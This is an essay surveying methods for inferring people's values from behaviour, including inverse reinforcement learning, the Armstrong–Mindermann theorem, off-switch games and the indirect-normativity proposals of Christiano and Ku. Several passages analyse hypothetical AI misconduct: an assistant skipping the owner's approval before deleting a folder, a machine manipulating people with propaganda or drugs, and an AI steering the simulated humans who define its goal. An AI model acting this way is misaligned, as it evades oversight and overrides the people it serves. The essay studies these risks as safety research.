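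Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, tries to infer what someone wants from how they act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but much harder to write for scrambling an egg. The inverse method starts with someone who can already scramble eggs and looks for a reward function that would explain their movements.

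Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two methods of inferring what people want from what they choose, developed independently in economics and machine learning. The largest published application they know of for the machine-learning method used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Knowing what people want also helps to predict what they would do in circumstances that nobody has observed. Economists, for example, have used their method to predict how Danes would respond to car taxes that Denmark has never tried. A simulator that corrects people's beliefs must likewise predict what they would choose if they believed something they don't.

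Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how they choose. A common one is that they choose well apart from random slips, written as P(a) ∝ e^(α·EU(a)). The probability of an action a rises with its expected utility EU(a), and a higher α means fewer slips. With α = 2, someone choosing between two options whose expected utilities differ by 1 picks the better one about 88% of the time.

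Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but mistakes caused by a false belief don't. A driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will take the longer route every morning. After a hundred mornings, an AI that assumes all mistakes are random will infer that she prefers the longer route.

### Doughnuts and closed noodle shops

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets every cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about their values. To avoid this, Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for false beliefs and temptation.

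The model represents a person's beliefs as probabilities, which the person updates when they see something new. It represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the person's impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

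Two imaginary diners, Alice and Beth, both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop but find doughnuts hard to resist at close range. Alice doesn't foresee the temptation, so she takes the shortest path to the café, passes the doughnut shop and goes in. Beth does foresee it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A machine that allowed only for random mistakes would have difficulty explaining either route, because neither woman takes the quickest way to where she ends up.

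The model infers what a diner wants by comparing many possible diners, each with a different combination of beliefs, preferences, impatience and tendency to make mistakes. For each one, it calculates how likely that diner would be to take the observed route, multiplies this by how plausible that diner was beforehand, and rescales the results to add up to one. Several explanations often remain plausible. Suppose Beth's route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café after finding the noodle shop closed. The more confident she was that the noodle shop was open, the more her route suggests that she likes noodles.

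Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's in three experiments:

- They showed 120 people Alice's or Beth's route, along with earlier trips suggesting that the diner liked the café. The participants knew that the diner had accurate beliefs, and rated explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
- Another 71 people saw one of the routes without the earlier trips or any assurance about the diner's beliefs, and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences were more common in their answers than temptation. For each route, the model and the participants agreed on the three best explanations.
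- A further 50 people watched a diner choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this diner really preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so too. With a margin of error of 7 points, the participants may have been evenly split.

These results suggest that people, like the model, account for false beliefs and temptation when they interpret someone's behaviour. The results can't show that the interpretations are correct, because the diners are imaginary and there is nothing to check the answers against. The researchers wanted a better standard than human guesses.

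### Fred's boxes in numbers

The same reasoning works for Fred, who asks for box A while the diamond is in box B. Suppose an observer thinks Fred is equally likely to want the diamond or to want box A for itself, perhaps because of his grandfather's spirit. If he wants the diamond, there is a 0.6 chance that he thinks it is in box A. If he wants box A for itself, he will certainly take it.

Fred picks box A. The probability that he wants the diamond falls to

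(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

It falls because only some diamond seekers would have picked box A, while everyone who wants that box for itself would have.

The observer then tells Fred where the diamond is, and he switches to box B. A diamond seeker would do this with probability 0.95, allowing for a small chance that he misheard. Someone attached to box A would do it with probability 0.05. The probability that Fred wants the diamond is now

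(0.375 × 0.95) / (0.375 × 0.95 + 0.625 × 0.05) = 0.356 / 0.3875 ≈ 0.92.

The observer can also use the calculation to infer what Fred believed. If Fred wanted the diamond, he must have asked for box A because he thought the diamond was there, so the observer is now 92% sure that he was mistaken.

This inference assumes that Fred learned a fact and that nobody talked him into wanting something new. Suppose that a salesman praised box B so skilfully that 95% of people would have switched, whatever they had wanted before. Both likelihoods are then 0.95, so the switch is not evidence of what Fred originally wanted, and the probability that it was the diamond stays at 0.375. An observer who mistook the sales talk for information would still arrive at 0.92 and be confident that Fred had wanted the diamond all along.

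### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

No amount of observation would remove such doubts, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They suppose that the machine already has the person's complete policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so there is nothing left to observe. The machine then tries to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π.

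For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Fred's behaviour is therefore compatible with his wanting diamonds, peace on earth or nothing.

This isn't surprising, since the theorem so far allows absurd planners. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. But some of the absurd pairs are very simple:

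- Fred wants nothing. His reward function is zero everywhere, and his planner just produces whatever he does.
- Fred is perfectly rational. His reward function gives 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and his planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Fred is perfectly anti-rational. His reward function gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and his planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

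The third kind of trick also works on a sensible explanation, in which a planner p and a reward function R produce the observed behaviour π. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If "Fred wants diamonds and pursues them fairly well" fits his behaviour, so does "Fred hates diamonds and is so bad at avoiding them that he pursues them fairly well".

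To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length K of the shortest computer program that describes something. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program recovers the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
2. Given the policy, another short program builds each of the three absurd pairs. So the complexity of each is at most K(π) plus a small constant.
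3. Combining these, each absurd pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
4. Turning a pair into its reversed version only takes two minus signs, so K(−p, −R) and K(p, R) are nearly equal.

The constants are small only in a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the right account of Fred, but they would have to know that account first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the absurd pairs either.

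Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in great detail. For example, seeing the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems larger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but even if the sensible account turned out to be the simplest of all, the account with every value reversed would be almost as simple.

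Scientists don't usually worry about choosing between theories that make identical predictions. Armstrong, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could refute one theory without refuting the other, so an engineer could use either. With preferences the choice matters, because a machine that serves someone will act on the reward function it has inferred for them. One commenter compares a person who drinks coffee but would rather not with a person who doesn't take heroin. A machine could explain drinking the coffee as a mistake, but it could also explain avoiding heroin as a mistake, since someone who tried it would probably behave as if they wanted more.

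The theorem shows that the calculation about Fred rests on an assumption. It seemed to reveal what he wanted because it left out a reversed Fred, who hates diamonds and always does what he thinks will serve him worst. Suppose the observer divides the initial 0.5 for "wants the diamond" equally between a normal Fred and a reversed one. The two behave identically, so the likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.95 apply to both. After Fred switches boxes, each has a probability of about 0.46, and no further experiment would separate them.

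### Calling a belief a delusion

Few people would take the reversed Fred seriously. The theorem is a bigger problem when ordinary observers disagree about what someone wants, as they often do when that person has delusions.

Suppose the observer tells Fred the truth and he still asks for box A. With the same likelihoods, the probability that he wants the diamond, rather than the box itself, falls to about 0.03. But Fred may want the diamond and have a delusion that it is in box A. If so, telling him the truth, which exposed an ordinary mistake, leads the observer to take his delusion for a value.

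The observer could allow for this, but would need to decide how common delusions are. Given the same behaviour from Fred, the probability that he wants the diamond is about 0.08 if one in ten diamond seekers who chose box A would never change their minds, and about 0.25 if half of them wouldn't.

An observer could offer Fred a loose diamond and see whether he takes it. Similarly, if the man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning his food eats heartily in a restaurant in another town, he probably wants to eat and fears the food in his kitchen. This is a good inference, but it assumes that people don't usually want to go hungry at home. Without that assumption, his behaviour could also mean that he values fasting at home.

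Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can derive them from observations alone. To label the man's belief a delusion, a machine would need at least three: a standard for what is true, an idea of how a sensible person responds to evidence, and an idea of what he probably wants. Psychiatrists use the same assumptions but rarely have to write them down.

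The choice of assumptions can determine how we interpret a case. Assuming that people want to live helps explain the behaviour of the man who fears poison. But if a patient with anorexia would rather be thin than alive, the same assumption implies that her refusal comes from an error in her planner. Without that assumption, her refusal may express what she values. The dispute over pathological values is about which assumption to make, so an AI could observe thousands of patients without settling it.

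It is just as hard to tell whether someone has been informed or manipulated. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that can take over a person's behaviour, for instance with propaganda or drugs. Afterwards, the person may still be rational but have new values, or may have the same values but be forced to act against them. Both accounts predict the same behaviour. The researchers suggest calling an intervention an override when it leads people to act badly by their own reward function. This definition is reasonable once the reward function is known, but a manipulative machine could choose the account under which its intervention isn't an override.

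Because their definition of an override has no natural default, it oddly also counts leaving someone irrational when the machine could have made them rational. A machine that maximised an irrational person's reward function would therefore have a reason to take control away from them. The researchers acknowledge that the definition doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity.

### Where normative assumptions could come from

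People constantly infer what others want and when they are mistaken, and their inferences often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this means we must already share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Several replies to their theorem propose ways to give a machine these assumptions.

We might infer a person's values partly from shared human psychology. Bayesian theory of mind explains a person's actions by finding the beliefs and values that make those actions most probable. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes extending it so that a machine can infer values from other values as well as from actions. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because he can infer this from other things that nearly everyone wants,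 such as staying healthy.

In his formula, the value of an outcome o is V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x). The term r(o) is the value the person places on the outcome for its own sake, and each Impact term is how much they believe the outcome changes the expected value of something else they care about, x. Suppose that avoiding the flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and that she puts her chance of avoiding it at 90% with a vaccination and 60% without. The vaccination is then worth 30 to her as a means of avoiding the flu. If she came to think it useless, that part of its value would fall to zero.

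When the belief behind a value changes, the machine recalculates the Impact terms and leaves r unchanged. For the widow who pays for a Mass, it would remove the benefit to her husband's soul and keep whatever the Mass was worth to her in itself. But the machine can infer only the total from her payment. If the Mass is worth 10 to her, she would behave the same way whether she valued the benefit to his soul at 10 and the ceremony at 0, or the reverse.

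De Font-Reaulx also denies that human values are irreducibly complex, arguing that most of them serve a smaller number of basic ones. He may be right, and such a structure would make it easier to predict what people want in new situations. But the structure alone doesn't answer the theorem, because the hierarchy would be just as simple with the sign of every value reversed. We reject the reversed hierarchy because we know what people are like. That knowledge works well in the case of scorpions, but less well for someone with an unusual illness or religion, whose values are hardest to guess from everyone else's.

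Another reply is to ask people what they want. But talking is also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes everything Fred would say. The reversed Fred, who hates diamonds, would tell us that he loves them. To learn anything from Fred's words, we must assume that he usually means what he says. This assumption is modest and sensible, but it can still lead to errors, because even the order of the questions can change how people describe their own values. It can also be unclear whether a statement reports a belief or expresses a value. When FF, who thinks that food is poison, also says that she deserves no care, she may be doing either.

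Examining how a person reaches a decision could help separate their values from their beliefs when their words and actions don't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls with a very strong hand that only four tens would beat. She may want money and judge from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the four tens. She makes the same call either way, but knowing whether she calls because she thinks she will probably win or probably lose would show which she wants.

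This works for Alice because the steps of her reasoning have names such as "chance of winning". A brain's states have no such labels, so someone has to work out what they represent. June Ku's proposal to read a person's values from a model of their brain would need a way to do this. Internal evidence still makes many explanations less plausible. Finding no process in Fred's brain that seeks out the worst option would be a good reason to dismiss the reversed Fred, but we would first have to be able to recognise such a process.

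A machine could also learn its assumptions from people's judgments of each other's mistakes. Researchers could collect thousands of cases in which observers say somebody acted on a false belief or gave in to temptation, and train the machine to make similar judgments. The experiments with Alice's and Beth's routes suggest it could match ordinary observers in simple cases. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes using foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to help specify what a person believes when judging an AI's behaviour. Such a model would presumably have learned from many judgments of this kind in its training data.

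Observers disagree about why people act as they do and what counts as rational, which makes their judgments difficult to use as a standard. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Averaging the judgments would give a machine a workable standard, but it would reflect the views of whoever took part.

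### When the person and the machine disagree about the facts

Recent work on assistance games runs into the same problem. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, proved in late 2025 that the machine will always leave the final decision to a rational person. If the person sometimes makes errors, the machine will leave them the decision only if it accounts for its uncertainty about their preferences.

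These guarantees can fail if the person and the machine hold different beliefs. Suppose an assistant wants to delete a folder because it knows there is a copy, but the owner doesn't know this. If the assistant asks, the owner will stop it, which would be the wrong choice by the owner's own preferences. The assistant then has a reason not to ask. Garber and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a version of the game in which each side sees different things. Benavoli and his co-authors acknowledge that differing beliefs undermine their results and leave the problem to future work.

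They also argue that a machine should learn a single function that predicts a person's choices directly, rather than model the person's probabilities and utilities separately. This is prudent if one only needs prediction. But a machine that has learned only the combined function has no separate model of the person's beliefs to correct, and there may be several ways to split the function into probabilities and utilities.

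One Fred is 90% sure the diamond is in box A and values a diamond at 1 wherever it is, so box A is worth 0.9 to him and box B is worth 0.1. A second Fred thinks the diamond is equally likely to be in either box, but he is partial to box A and would value a diamond at 1.8 there and only 0.2 in box B. The boxes are therefore worth the same to him as to the first Fred. If the value of everything else he might win depends on the diamond's location in the same proportion, the two Freds will make the same choices, even after both see the same new evidence.

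The two Freds behave the same way, but applying the same correction to their beliefs leads to opposite advice. If a simulator assigns box A a 30% chance of holding the diamond and replaces each Fred's probabilities with its own, boxes A and B become worth 0.3 and 0.7 to the Fred who overestimates box A, so he should take box B. They become worth 0.54 and 0.14 to the Fred who is partial to box A, so he should take box A.

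The usual solution is to assume that an outcome's value doesn't depend on the state of the world, so a diamond is worth the same in either box. This assumption is harmless for most people choosing between boxes, but it would be wrong for Fred if he cared about box A because of his grandfather.

Newer models of assistance usually assume that the person and the machine start with the same beliefs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), like earlier work, gives them the same initial probabilities about what the person wants. Even in the game that Garber and colleagues study, the two sides differ only because they have seen different things, so sharing what they have seen would end the disagreement. This is true of the owner of the folder, but someone with a delusion may look at all the machine's evidence and keep the same belief.

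Researchers have made more progress where they know what kind of error to expect. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, consider people who act sensibly on faulty memories, like someone who looks for a phone in odd places because they have forgotten where they left it. Their program keeps many guesses about how quickly a person forgets and, for each, many guesses about what the person remembers. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. In a simulated maze, it inferred how forgetful the simulated person was in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use this to decide whether a hint about the past is enough or the person needs to be told what to do. But the researchers gave the program the maze and a general model of how memories fade. Nobody has a comparable model of how delusions form that would fit every patient.

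Doubtful choices can also be more informative than clear ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who must choose between two actions without knowing all the facts. A doctor who treats the obviously ill and not the obviously well reveals little about how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment. If she treats patients with a 10% chance of being ill but none with a lower chance, she apparently considers a missed illness about nine times as bad. The paper proves that its method recovers such a trade-off exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally, under certain conditions that limit how the person can go wrong.

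Knowing someone's values wouldn't fully reveal their beliefs either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine this for AI agents, assuming that an observer can see how well each decision turns out by the agent's own measure. They describe a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments work on ordinary patients. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease fit everything the AI has done so far. One favours the first treatment for these patients and the other favours the second, so the observer can't tell which the AI will choose. People's beliefs are at least as hard to infer, since nobody can observe as directly how good an outcome is for them.

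*MA-UITD* (October 2026) presents a method for inferring what several interacting agents want, but still leaves the joint inference of their beliefs and rewards to future work. It also warns that in situations unlike any in its data, the inferred rewards depend mostly on the method's assumptions. A simulation that gives someone beliefs they have never held may put them in such a situation.

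## Simulated people who do their own thinking: Christiano's and Ku's proposals

A simulator wouldn't have to separate a person's beliefs from their values if it copied the whole person, mistakes included, gave the copy plenty of time to think, and adopted whatever the copy decided. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned this idea into a precise goal for an AI. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find out what is good instead of telling it directly. Christiano, an AI researcher, knew of no earlier precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

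In Christiano's scheme, the simulated person chooses what to learn, whom to consult and which convictions to give up. Unlike in Yudkowsky's scheme, nobody outside the simulation corrects anything.

### From a person to a number

The definition has three steps:

1. Specify a person mathematically. Researchers put a volunteer in a closed environment and record what the volunteer perceives and does. They then define the person as the simplest model that fits this record, roughly the shortest program that gives the same responses to the same inputs.
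2. Place this model in a hypothetical environment with centuries to think and a very powerful computer. The person can use the computer to study, to simulate other people and work with them, or even to design new AIs.
3. Take whatever the person finally enters at a terminal as the definition of a utility U, which the real AI tries to make as large as possible.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is an exact definition even though nobody could count the primes. Similarly, the AI doesn't have to run the simulation as long as it can reason about the likely result. Christiano hoped that, since we can do this, an AI as clever as we are could too, perhaps by watching us or asking us questions. One commenter warned that in practice the AI might still need to run the simulation, and use up the universe to do so.

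In this version, U is a single number, not a list of scores for different outcomes. U can still guide the AI if its value depends on what the AI does. Suppose simulated Fred ends his centuries of thought by writing a program that works out how the real AI behaves, then returns 0.9 if the AI protects his islands and 0.1 if it doesn't. An AI designed to make U high will protect the islands.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is less of an obstacle here because Christiano needs to predict only what the person would do, and the Fred who loves diamonds would type the same thing at the terminal as the reversed Fred who hates them. The scheme still needs the normative assumption that what people say after long reflection is what they value. This assumption is simpler than a full theory of human error, but the scheme depends heavily on it.

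Finding the person in the record is also difficult. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, pointed out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe. We would then have learned nothing about the person alone. He also warned that if an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person, the shortest program might describe that agent, who could make the "person" behave differently as soon as the record ended.

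### Errors that come along with the person

The model copies a person's delusions as faithfully as everything else. The man who believes his neighbours are poisoning his food would have centuries to study chemistry and test the food, but he might decide that the neighbours control the computer. Some of his suspicions would also now be true, since people would have recorded him, copied him and put him in a strange environment.

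Researchers could choose a different volunteer. One commenter worried that a "village fool" would fail at the task, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Choosing someone sensible may be good enough for finding a decent goal for an AI that serves everybody. But this choice doesn't reveal what the frightened man wants, and whoever picks the volunteer has already judged whose beliefs are sound.

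The people who build the environment also have influence. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But we seem to care about other people's suffering partly because we can suffer ourselves, so a person who had not been hungry for three hundred years might come to care less about famine. The builders must also decide how long the simulation runs. The post concludes that the proposal replaces a question about right and wrong with one about running time, for which nobody has good intuitions.

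This goes a little too far, because some choices might make no difference. The builders could in principle test for that by comparing the answers from several environments. If the answers disagreed, though, the builders would have to choose one, and the simulated person couldn't make that choice for them.

### Drift and dangerous ideas

Even a sensible person could go wrong over such a long time. Suppose that each year the person has a one in a thousand chance of becoming deranged or permanently adopting a terrible idea. The chance of this happening within 500 years is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The researchers could instead run a hundred copies for five years each and have every copy leave notes for the next. No copy would be alone for long, but a persuasive mistake could spread through the notes.

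*An argument against indirect normativity* hints at a weakness involving ideas that harm whoever thinks of them. It doesn't spell out the argument, but the danger is easy to imagine. A person with centuries to think and a huge computer will explore many more ideas than anyone has before, and if one of them is captivating but false, no outsider will intervene.

The person might guard against persuasion by checking how much it affected them. In a discussion of preferences that depend on which philosopher someone happens to meet, a commenter suggested telling that person about the dependence and asking what they think of it. Simulated Fred could check himself by giving different books to several copies of himself, but only if he doubted his own conclusions enough to try.

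In another discussion, a commenter argued that we can already describe from outside how people in an ideal environment might become "twisted", for instance through social pressure. If we can recognise such a result as a failure, human values can't just be whatever the process produces. The result would at best be evidence of what we value, which is how Muehlhauser and Williamson treated their parliament's decisions. But Christiano's AI would maximise U either way.

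### Influence by the AI itself

Wei Dai also warned that the AI might influence the person who is defining its goal. Suppose the simulated person tries to predict the AI's behaviour before defining the goal, perhaps by running a copy of it. The AI can foresee this, and could behave in whatever way leads the person to choose a goal that is easy to maximise. Wei Dai called this "acausal" control, because the AI sends no signal into the simulation and influences the person only through their predictions of it. He came to consider this danger a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

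Vladimir Nesov, another participant, replied that the AI has no such influence if nothing in the simulation depends on it. He called this a reverse AI box problem. The usual problem is keeping a dangerous AI inside a box, but here the people are in the box and have to keep the AI out. The simulation should take no input, and the people in it shouldn't run this AI or any other unsafe one.

Christiano answered that once the simulated people are powerful enough, they do let the AI in, because that is how they control it. Nesov was puzzled at first, but then said that the AI is supposed to influence the final number, but not the people who write the formula. For example, it may raise Fred's result from 0.1 to 0.9 by protecting the islands, but it should have no part in his choice of those scores. Wei Dai thought Christiano saw this only as a rule of caution. Once the simulated people understood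 enough theory, they might safely drop the rule and work out what the AI would do under different definitions.

The simulated people would have to judge for themselves when they understood enough. Nesov's rule seems right for the early stages, but people the AI had already influenced might be sure they no longer needed the rule.

### Delegating to people in the real world

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report that Christiano co-wrote, is mainly about getting an AI to report what it knows, such as whether someone has tampered with the sensors guarding a diamond. It also sketches a new version of indirect normativity. Fred can currently judge only the near-term consequences of an action, so he picks people he would trust to judge further ahead, such as a slightly wiser version of himself whom the AI has kept safe. They pick others in turn. After many rounds, the people chosen understand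 enough to have opinions about the far future, and those opinions define the utility.

When Wei Dai asked why he had changed the proposal, Christiano said it wasn't clear that an AI able to acquire power could also reason about the abstract 2012 definition. To a lesser extent, he also worried that hypothetical humans very unlike real ones might reach bad or different conclusions. The new version requires predictions about people living in the real world under their AI's protection, which should be easier to make. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were helping to define a utility function.

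Wei Dai suspected that some links in the chain would be people in very unlikely futures, whom the AI had no practical need to predict. He also asked how the last person, busy with their own life, would form an opinion about what today's person should do. One could copy them into a virtual room and ask, but the copy would know it was not in the real world.

Christiano replied that the AI would ask people only about their own future. If the AI couldn't give them what they wanted, for instance because it had failed to gather enough resources, it would go back and consider a different path. The people wouldn't know this was about to happen. He conceded that the strong form of this probably can't work. People who grew wiser might realise that something in their past had gone wrong, and keep quiet because reporting it would prevent their own future from happening. He thought any approach would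 have a problem if people regretted how they had deliberated early on.

This version has an advantage over the closed room for someone with a delusion, because the people in the chain would still have friends and doctors who could disagree with them. But the man who fears his neighbours makes the first choice, and he may well trust only successors who fear them too. Many short distances, in Yudkowsky's terms, can also add up to a long one. Each person in the chain may find the next one's views reasonable, while Fred would find the last one's incomprehensible.

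### Working out where the thinking would lead

Christiano's proposals depend on where the deliberation takes place. Someone who discussed the 2012 version with him wanted to avoid this dependence by using how people behave with more or less time to think to infer what they would eventually conclude.

For example, suppose a patient is 90% sure that homeopathy works better than conventional medicine. He then learns that a controlled trial favoured conventional medicine. If he has no time to think, he doesn't connect the trial with the question of what works, and takes the homeopathic pill. If he has time, he sees the connection and takes the conventional one. Even if he is usually in a hurry and mostly takes homeopathic pills, the method would infer that he wants whichever pill works.

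Christiano doubted that one could work out what people would conclude without simulating their thinking. He gave the example of a committee that hasn't yet found a good compromise. He couldn't see how to infer the compromise from the committee's past decisions, except by working out how its members would reflect and then running that process. The method also assumes that further thought brings people closer to the truth. That is true of the patient, but someone with an elaborate delusion may use the extra time to fit more of his life into the delusion.

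### Reading a person's own standards from the brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI looks for the standards by which people judge their own values and applies those, rather than leaving the whole person to think. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), which introduces the proposal, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The aim is to solve the philosophical problems before the engineering ones.

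The program searches for a "decision algorithm" that describes a brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences instead of physical states. This algorithm must match the brain's causal structure and summarise its behaviour compactly, and should make the person as coherent, and as good at pursuing their own ends, as the facts allow. The program then works out what those beliefs and preferences refer to. In Ku's view, the simplest minds refer only to their own sensory states, and reference to other things has to be built up from reference to those states.

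Some of the preferences it finds are higher-order norms, which people use to decide what to value or how to make decisions. Fred's belief that hatred is never an acceptable reason to kill could be one. The program considers many ways the person's life might continue and combines the values they would hold in each. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own norms and contain less "distortion". *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* adds that another function combines different people's values by finding something like a centre of gravity between them.

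Suppose in one possible future, Fred investigates his grandfather's spirit the way he thinks such things should be investigated, and ends up valuing his guardianship of the box at 2 out of 10. In another, he falls in with people who mock anyone who doubts the spirit, and values the guardianship at 9. A plain average would be 5.5. If the program gives these futures weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4.

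When asked in the discussion of the *New MetaEthical.AI Summary* how the program could measure distortion, Ku defined it as any change in a person's values that isn't governed by satisfying their higher-order norms. This definition is useful if the program has identified the norms correctly. Ku officially takes no position on what people's norms are, but suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

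### People who want their views frozen

Wei Dai preferred Christiano's 2012 design in one respect, because it relies on fewer assumptions about what morality is. In the comments on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, he also raised a difficulty for Ku's proposal. People's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on what wins them status, so if many people are in groups that reward certainty, they may want to freeze their moral views against further change or reflection. Dai asked what the program should do with that wish.

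Ku agreed that status and other biases shape people's views, but replied that the program would leave these influences out and follow only correct reasoning from a person's norms. In Ku's proposal, what people consciously want matters little unless the standards they use when they reflect support it. Ku thought status games were a bigger problem for Christiano's proposal, which simulates people's biases along with their reasoning. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, go subtly insane in their strange circumstances, or gradually turn into different people. Ku regarded precautions against these failures as "epicycles" added to correct for bad input.

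This reply works for some people who want their views frozen. Suppose Fred vows never to listen to doubts about celestial beings because his neighbours admire such vows. If he thinks people should generally form their beliefs by looking for themselves, the vow conflicts with his own standard, and the program can disregard it. But he may have grown up believing that loyalty to his ancestors' teaching is the highest standard. The vow then follows from his norms, and the program would have to keep it, even though social pressure may have produced those norms too.

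In Christiano's closed environment, Fred would at least be away from the neighbours who admire his vow, and might lose interest in it. But he might also simulate those neighbours for company, or keep the vow for five hundred years even without them.

### Whose judgment counts as correction

Under Christiano's proposals, something counts as an error only if the simulated person, or someone they trust, comes to see it as one. Ku's program can find errors that the person would never admit. The man who fears his neighbours would probably laugh at a stranger who inferred poison from a slightly bitter soup. His own belief is unfounded by that standard, so the program could correct it without his agreement. This seems to be an advantage for someone whose illness prevents him from applying his own standards to himself.

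The program first has to identify his standard of evidence. It might be "don't infer poison from a bitter taste", or the same rule with an exception for his own kitchen. The version with the exception fits his behaviour better, but the plain rule is simpler and makes him more coherent. Whoever decides how much simplicity and coherence should count relative to fit helps decide whether he has a delusion or an unusual standard of evidence.

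Ku recognises that a mistake in the theory could have serious consequences and would add safeguards, such as making the AI show its work and checking its answers to unrelated philosophical problems. Christiano's scheme builds in less theory, but it has no similar way to help the man. If he is still afraid of the soup after his centuries of study, his fear becomes part of the AI's goal.

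## Whether values that survive reflection can be trusted

A simulator could test the values of the man who fears his neighbours before making them a machine's goal. The simulated person would look back over what they now value and how they came to value it, and the simulator would accept the values only on two conditions:

1. Judging by their own standards, the person would keep the values.
2. Judging by the same standards, the person approves of the process that led to them.

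The first condition is reflective stability. The second is needed because people can be content with their values even if they object to how they acquired them. Suppose the simulated Fred no longer wants to guard his grandfather's box after twenty years of schooling. He then learns that his teachers removed every book that argued for guarding it. He may still not want to guard the box, but if he thinks people should hear both sides, he will object to how he was taught. The simulator would then have to discard the result or repeat the schooling with the missing books.

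### Errors that people can find in themselves

Most people would fail the first condition today. Yudkowsky describes any given human as "inconsistent under reflection", because we all have parts of ourselves that we would change if we could. Fred's plan to kill Steve fails because it comes from hatred, which Fred considers a bad reason to kill. Circular preferences fail too, because few people would defend their results on reflection. The person who ranks three pizza toppings in a circle might pay a coin for each swap, and after three swaps would have the original pizza and three fewer coins.

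Reflection can also expose a mistaken theory. At sixteen, Yudkowsky had a view of morality on which a powerful self-improving AI would turn out well without anyone giving it goals. He says he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

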